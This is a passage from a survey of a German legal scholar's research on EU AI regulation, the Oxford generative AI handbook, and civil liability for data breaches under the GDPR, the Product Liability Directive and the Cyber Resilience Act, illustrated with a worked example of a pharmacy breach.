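By April 2026, Crossref, a registry of academic publications, had counted 330 citations of the FAccT paper, which is a lot for a legal paper less than three years old. Researchers noticed the paper, though some may have cited it only in passing or to disagree with it.

Engel's contribution cannot be separated from that of his co-authors, because all the 2023 texts discussed here are joint work except Hacker's testimony and statement. Some of the ideas can be traced to Hacker's earlier research. He had published on discrimination by algorithms in 2018, and his testimony takes the proposal for a sustainability assessment from his 2022 paper on AI liability. Stanford CRFM credits the three-layer proposal to Hacker alone, although the text he quoted to the German parliament came from the paper with Engel and Mauer.

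## The generative AI handbook and research on liability since 2024

In 2024 Engel published an eight-page article on the final AI Act in the German journal *KIR*, this time without Hacker. Its title translates as "Generative AI, foundation models and general-purpose AI models in the AI Act: fitting mosaic pieces?"

These rules apply to different companies. If a firm builds a homework chatbot on another company's model, the model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models, and the firm has to make sure students know they are talking to a machine. If schools also use the chatbot to grade exams, the high-risk rules apply too. Whether the firm can meet those rules depends partly on what the developer tells it, a concern the 2023 paper had already raised.

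According to his list of selected talks, Engel also spoke about the Act and lessons for Britain in an online talk for the University of Sunderland in February 2024, and about the Act at a Fraunhofer symposium in Cologne on AI assessment that September.

### The Oxford handbook

Engel's largest project with Hacker since the ChatGPT paper is the *Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*. They edit it with Sarah Hammer, an executive director at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, and Brent Mittelstadt, a professor of data ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute.

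Sources give different publication dates for the book. Heidelberg University's list of July 2025 dates it 2025 but marks Engel's two chapters as forthcoming. Schweitzer, a German bookseller, listed *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (2026) as a 976-page hardback due about 25 August 2026. The Portobello Bookshop (2026) gave the same date and a price of £175. Both are advance notices, so they do not confirm that the book came out on time.

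The handbook's 45 chapters consist of an introduction, nine chapters on technical and ethical foundations, 17 on regulation, nine on applications, and nine on particular countries and international questions. The applications range from arbitration to advice for small farmers in sub-Saharan Africa.

In the first chapter, *Introduction to the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, Hacker, Engel and colleagues consider whether the technology is a paradigm shift or a temporary hype and survey the law that applies to it. In their view, the older laws, which they call the "Old Guard", still regulate generative AI more tightly than the "Newcomers". The abstract does not list the laws in each group, but the Old Guard presumably includes the GDPR and copyright law, and the Newcomers the AI Act.

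There was good evidence for this at the time. In 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to force ChatGPT offline there for about a month. But the comparison was bound to favour the older laws, because the editors had a preprint online by July 2025 and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only that August. The editors acknowledged that the balance might change once the new laws took full effect.

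Engel wrote chapter 26, "Generative AI and Copyright", alone. He had given a talk with the same title in July 2023 at a Geneva workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. The subject covers at least two problems, namely whether developers may copy protected works to train a model and who, if anyone, owns what the model produces. His clearest known position on copyright is still from 2023, when he and his co-authors wanted to soften the duty to disclose protected training material. Herbert Zech wrote the chapter on AI and patents, Engel's earlier speciality.

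Three of the four editors belong to the International Expert Consortium on the Regulation, Economics, and Computer Science of AI (RECSAI). According to Schweitzer, Hacker co-founded and co-leads it, Hammer is co-chair, and Engel is a founding member.

Contributors to the handbook do not all share the editors' views. The chapter *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to regulate the most capable AI systems. A regulator could set a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or a precise rule, such as a fixed test for dangerous capabilities. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as regulators gain expertise.

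Schuett and colleagues say this depends on several assumptions, including that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be better if developers cannot. They also focus on the developers of powerful models, whereas in the 2023 paper Engel and his co-authors wanted most risk management to depend on how a model is used. Engel's own publications do not show whether he agrees with Schuett and colleagues.

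### Damages as a reason to invest in cybersecurity

Since 2024 Engel has worked mainly on a different problem. His project at the Weizenbaum Institute examines whether civil liability law can ensure cybersecurity.

A company pays for its own security, but its customers suffer much of the harm when criminals steal their data. Customers can rarely judge a company's security in advance, so they cannot easily avoid careless companies. The company therefore has a reason to spend too little on security. If it has to compensate the victims, it bears more of the cost of the harm.

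The main legal basis is Article 82 of the GDPR, which lets people claim damages from an organisation that has harmed them by violating the regulation. The harm can be financial or non-material, such as distress. According to the case law summarised in DFN's *Haftungsrisiken bei Datenschutzverstößen* (2025), the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but a violation alone does not count as damage.

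Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk, not to guarantee perfect protection. What is appropriate depends on factors such as the state of the art, the cost and the kind of data the organisation handles. Victims usually don't know these details about the company they want to sue. In mass claims before German courts, the outcome often depends on who has to prove what, according to *Schadenersatz wegen DSGVO-Verstößen*, a law firm's overview of such cases.

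The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this problem in a case from Bulgaria. In July 2019, hackers broke into the National Revenue Agency's computers, and tax and social security data on millions of people appeared online, according to Mondaq's *ECJ rules on liability and compensation in the event of cyberattacks*. Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the agency €2.6 million that August, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*. The fine amounted to roughly 43 cents for each of the about six million people affected, but they received none of it.

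Some of the victims sued because they feared misuse of their data. The result was the CJEU's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) judgment of 14 December 2023. The CJEU gave four answers in its summary:

- A successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. The national court has to examine the measures.
- The organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate.
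- It can be liable even though criminals carried out the attack, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage.
- Fear that others will misuse the data can count as non-material damage.

The second answer helps claimants most. The Court derived it partly from the GDPR's accountability principle, under which organisations must be able to show that they comply (BvD-News, 2024).

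### A data breach in court

Suppose hackers enter an online pharmacy's systems through a known flaw in its shop software and publish the names and orders of its 200,000 customers on a criminal forum. The software's maker had released a fix five months earlier, but the pharmacy had not installed it. One customer, who had ordered HIV medication, sues for damages.

| Question | Who has to prove it | Likely result |
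|---|---|---|
| Did the breach expose her data? | Customer | Yes, her order is on the forum |
| Was the security appropriate? | Pharmacy | Probably not, unless it can justify the five-month delay |
| Did the violation cause her damage? | Customer | Yes, if the hackers used that flaw |
| Is her fear of misuse well founded? | Customer | Yes, given the data and where it appeared |
| Was the pharmacy free of all responsibility? | Pharmacy | No, blaming the hackers is not enough |

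If the hackers had used an unknown flaw, the pharmacy could probably show that its security was appropriate, and the customer would lose. She would also have a much weaker case if they had taken only encrypted files without the key. CMS's *Neues vom EuGH zum DSGVO-Schadensersatz* stresses that a claimant must show that the fear is justified in the particular circumstances.

The GDPR has no rules for calculating damages, so national courts apply their own law. The computer magazine iX (2023) reported that a Munich court awarded €2,500 to a customer of the investment company Scalable Capital after hackers attacked one of its service providers, even though the provider had certified IT security. In November 2024, in a case about Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted mere loss of control over data as damage, but suggested compensation of only about €100.

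### Engel's reading and the limits of the claim

Engel first wrote about the Bulgarian case in a paper in the proceedings of INFORMATIK 2024, the annual conference of the German Informatics Society. The paper's title asks whether the ruling on the burden of proof is a "Wendepunkt" (turning point) for private damages claims. He published an expanded and revised version in the journal *ZfDR* in 2025, with a title about asserting the claim and its "Grenzen" (limits).

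In October 2024, between the two versions, he gave a talk in Amsterdam called "The GDPR as a beacon of hope for cybersecurity". The titles suggest that he sees promise in these claims but does not expect them to solve the problem on their own. They are weak evidence, because none includes a conclusion or the limits he has in mind.

One limit is that too few people may sue. Suppose better security would cost the pharmacy €300,000 a year and reduce the annual risk of a breach from 5% to 1%. If every customer recovered €100, a breach would cost €20 million. Cutting the risk by four percentage points would then save an expected €800,000 a year, more than the security costs. If only 2% of customers claimed, it would save €16,000. The pharmacy would need to expect 75,000 claims per breach to break even. Fines, legal costs and lost business would strengthen the case for better security, but an easier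 burden of proof may still not be enough if few customers claim.

Collective claims can help. Since October 2023, German consumer associations have been able to sue for payments to consumers who register. Litigation funders also have a reason to gather small claims, and one supported the Scalable Capital customer.

Another limit is that victims may get money without getting better security. LG Traunstein (2026), a regional court in Bavaria, held that a claimant cannot simply request an order for state-of-the-art protection, because such an order would not define the necessary measures. It also held that a breach of information, transparency or organisational duties does not justify damages on its own.

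The burden of proof could also encourage companies to produce better records rather than better systems. *BGH-Urteil* (2025), published in *iX*, is more optimistic and recommends good protection against attacks as the best defence to mass claims. How far that works depends on the courts. If judges examine what a company actually did, as the Court of Justice requires, written security policies will not be enough.

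Engel's background in private international law is also useful here, because a data breach can affect people in twenty countries, whose courts may award different damages for the same fear. The Rome II Regulation does not clearly settle which country's law determines the amount of damages, because it excludes violations of privacy and lawyers disagree about whether that exclusion covers data protection claims. In 2025, Engel published a chapter on private enforcement and private international law in the EU's digital market.

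His interest in Article 82 began before the Bulgarian judgment. In 2022 he wrote a chapter on whether losing data is material damage, and in 2023 he wrote a case note on the article's purpose.

### Liability for insecure products

Article 82 applies to the pharmacy but normally not to the company that made its shop software, unless that company also handled the customers' data. In November 2024 Engel spoke in Kassel about two new EU laws that cover manufacturers, the revised Product Liability Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act.

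The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, and courts must consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to provide a necessary security update.

The victim generally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the product violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

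The directive covers a narrower range of damage than the GDPR, including injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the destruction or corruption of private data. If a faulty app erased a customer's family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them. Her fear about a leaked medical order would not qualify unless it led to a recognised illness. For defective products, the directive settles part of what Engel asked in 2022 about lost data.

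The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to software. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities, provide updates, and limit the data a product processes to what it needs. ULD's *Mit Sicherheit ein Datenschutzverstoß?* (2025) compares this limit on data with the almost identical principle in the GDPR. The Act does not create its own claim for damages, but a violation can help a victim prove a defect under the directive.

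Neither law fully applied in early December 2026. Member states had until 9 December to adopt the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of their duties begin on 11 December 2027, so the two laws will work together only gradually.

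### Patents for banned AI and digital private international law

Engel also continues to work in his older fields. In 2025 he and David Faber published an article on whether inventors can patent AI practices that the AI Act prohibits. European patent law excludes inventions whose commercial use would violate public order or morality, but a legal ban on that use is not enough by itself to exclude an invention.

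The AI Act, for example, bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but allows it there for medical or safety reasons, so refusing every patent on the technology would also affect lawful uses. However, a patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using the invention and does not permit anyone to use it. The title of Faber and Engel's paper identifies this problem but not their solution.

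Engel and Sophia Schwemmer also edited a volume on digitalisation and private international law, which collects papers from a 2025 conference for young scholars in Heidelberg. On its page for *Digitalisierung und IPR* (2026), Mohr Siebeck announced a 250-page book for January 2026.

### The share of AI in his publications

Heidelberg University's July 2025 list of Engel's publications gives a rough measure of how far he has turned to AI. The table counts a publication as about AI if its title names AI or a technology that relies on it. It includes blog posts and forthcoming works, and counts each new edition separately.

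| Period | All items | AI items | AI items with Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 onwards | 23 | 12 | 7 |

The last row includes a 2024 chapter on facial recognition by German public authorities, whose title does not mention AI, and the second edition of the patent chapter with Heinze. Excluding those two leaves ten AI items. All three AI items from 2020 to 2022 concern patents.

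The seven items with Hacker come from only two projects. Five are versions of the ChatGPT argument or comments related to it, and the other two are the handbook and its introduction. Engel also wrote the handbook's copyright chapter alone. Outside these two projects, his only new AI publications since 2023 are the *KIR* article, the facial recognition chapter and the article with Faber.

The count also excludes his recent work on cybersecurity, because the titles do not mention AI. Engel lists seven talks from late September 2024 to May 2025, of which six were about cybersecurity and liability and one was about the AI Act.
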